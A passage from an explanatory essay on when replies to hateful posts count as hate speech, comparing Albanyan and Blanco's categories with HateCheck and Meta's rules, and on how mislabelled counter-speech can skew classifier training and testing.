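| "You're an idiot." | The author, for what they wrote | No |
| "Bigots are scum." | People who hold a view | No |
| "Typical stupid woman." | The author, for being a woman | Yes |
| "Christians like you are disgusting." | Christians | Yes |

Albanyan and Blanco write that attacking the author of a hateful tweet is "arguably a form of hate speech". Under the HateCheck definition, only replies like the last two are hate speech. Albanyan and Blanco's category of attacks includes derogatory remarks about protected groups as well as personal ones. In one of their examples, a man boasts about having sex with another man's girlfriend and uses a sexist word for her. The other man replies by using the same word for the first man's mother. The reply counts as opposing hate, but it also demeans women. Neither study reports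 how much counter-speech attacks a protected group, so the share that is hate speech is unknown.

Meta's exception for condemnation doesn't protect the reply about Christians, because the writer is expressing contempt in their own voice. A site can remove "You're an idiot" if it breaks the rules on bullying, but it shouldn't record the reply as hate speech. If the site later trains a classifier on its own decisions, a mislabelled insult to a bigot becomes an example of hate against a protected group.

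Testers face the same problem. If they collect real replies to hate and count every flag as a mistake, they will blame the classifier for some correct decisions, because some of those replies are themselves abusive. Using only polite replies would miss most of what people write. Yu and colleagues found that stock phrases such as "are inappropriate" and "should be avoided" made up 5.6% of the replies in a collection written on request, but found no such generic wording in their own data. A fair test would use real replies, including those with swearing, and have people check each one for abuse of a protected group before running the classifier.
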